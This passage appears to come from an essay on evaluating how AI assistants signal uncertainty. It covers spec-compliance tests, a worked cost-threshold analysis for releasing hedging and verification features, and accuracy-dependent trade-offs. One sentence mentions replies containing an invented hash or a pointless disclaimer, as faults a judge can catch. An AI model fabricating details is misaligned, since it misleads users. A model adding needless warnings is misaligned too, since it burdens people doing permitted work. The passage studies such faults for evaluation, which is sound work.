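Cognitive forcing works better for questions the reader can attempt herself. She can work out the acceleration of a block before seeing the chatbot's answer, and a difference between the two answers would alert her to a mistake. Asking her to guess a dose of labetalol first would achieve little, since she has no basis for a guess. A button that opens the drug's leaflet at the right page would be more useful than a delay.

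### Deciding whether to release a change

A developer can first test whether the model's replies follow the published rules. Guo and Wolfe describe OpenAI's set of tests for this. Outside researchers have built another, *SpecEval* (2025), with 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They collected responses from 16 models and used language models to judge them.

A judge can easily spot an invented hash or a pointless disclaimer in a single reply, but it can't tell whether "I think" was the right wording, because that depends on how often the model is right when it uses those words. Testing the rule on uncertainty therefore also requires the calibration and discrimination measures used for a chatbot's record.

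Even an assistant that passes these tests may not improve people's decisions. In a hypothetical test, a new design combines better hedges with a verification button. The share of right answers that people use falls from 90% to 84%, and the share of wrong answers they use falls from 70% to 45%. The gap between the two rates grows from 20 to 39 points, so people are much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

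Whether they are better off depends on how many answers of each kind they see. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, then out of every 100 answers:

right answers no longer used = 90 × (0.90 − 0.84) = 5.4

wrong answers no longer used = 10 × (0.70 − 0.45) = 2.5

The change is worthwhile if the average loss from using a wrong answer is more than 2.16 times (5.4 ÷ 2.5) the average loss from not using a right one.

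In the earlier examples, accepting a wrong starting dose of labetalol costs $5,000 and rejecting a right one costs $200. The ratio is 25, so the developer should release the change for questions like this. For the colour of a cartoon turtle, the loss might be 50 cents either way, from embarrassment if the user accepts a wrong answer or from two minutes of searching if they reject a right one. The ratio is 1, so the same change would make users slightly worse off.

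The threshold also depends on the assistant's accuracy. If people's behaviour stays the same, it changes as follows.

| Answers that are right | Right answers lost per 100 | Errors avoided per 100 | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 | 12.5 | 0.24 times an unused right answer |
| 80% | 4.8 | 5.0 | 0.96 times |
| 90% | 5.4 | 2.5 | 2.16 times |
| 95% | 5.7 | 1.25 | 4.56 times |
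| 99% | 5.9 | 0.25 | 23.8 times |

A design that was clearly worthwhile for a weak model can become a burden with a better one. At 99% accuracy, even the labetalol example only just passes. People would probably behave differently too as they noticed the improvement, so the developer should repeat the test with each new model instead of only updating the first column.

The calculation leaves out the time the design takes. If a required button adds five seconds to every answer, and users' time is worth $15 an hour, the button costs about $2 per 100 answers. That is far less than the savings on drug doses, but more than anyone could gain from questions about film. The calculation also assumes that people who reject a wrong answer avoid the whole loss, though some will make a different mistake instead.

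The measured rates are uncertain as well. If the developer tested each version on 400 right answers and 400 wrong ones, with a different person judging each, the fall from 90% to 84% would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points, and the fall from 70% to 45% a margin of nearly 7. The true threshold could then be from about 0.4 to 4. This makes no difference for labetalol, because 25 is far above that range. For a question where an error is three times as harmful as an unused right answer, the developer would need a larger test.

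Because the answer differs so much between topics, the developer can decide separately for each one. The assistant could open the leaflet and show a verification button for drug doses, and answer film questions without either. This resembles OpenAI's rule that high stakes call for more explicit warnings. But the system would have to recognise which questions are serious, and that may not be obvious when a patient asks only "is 500 a normal amount to start on?"
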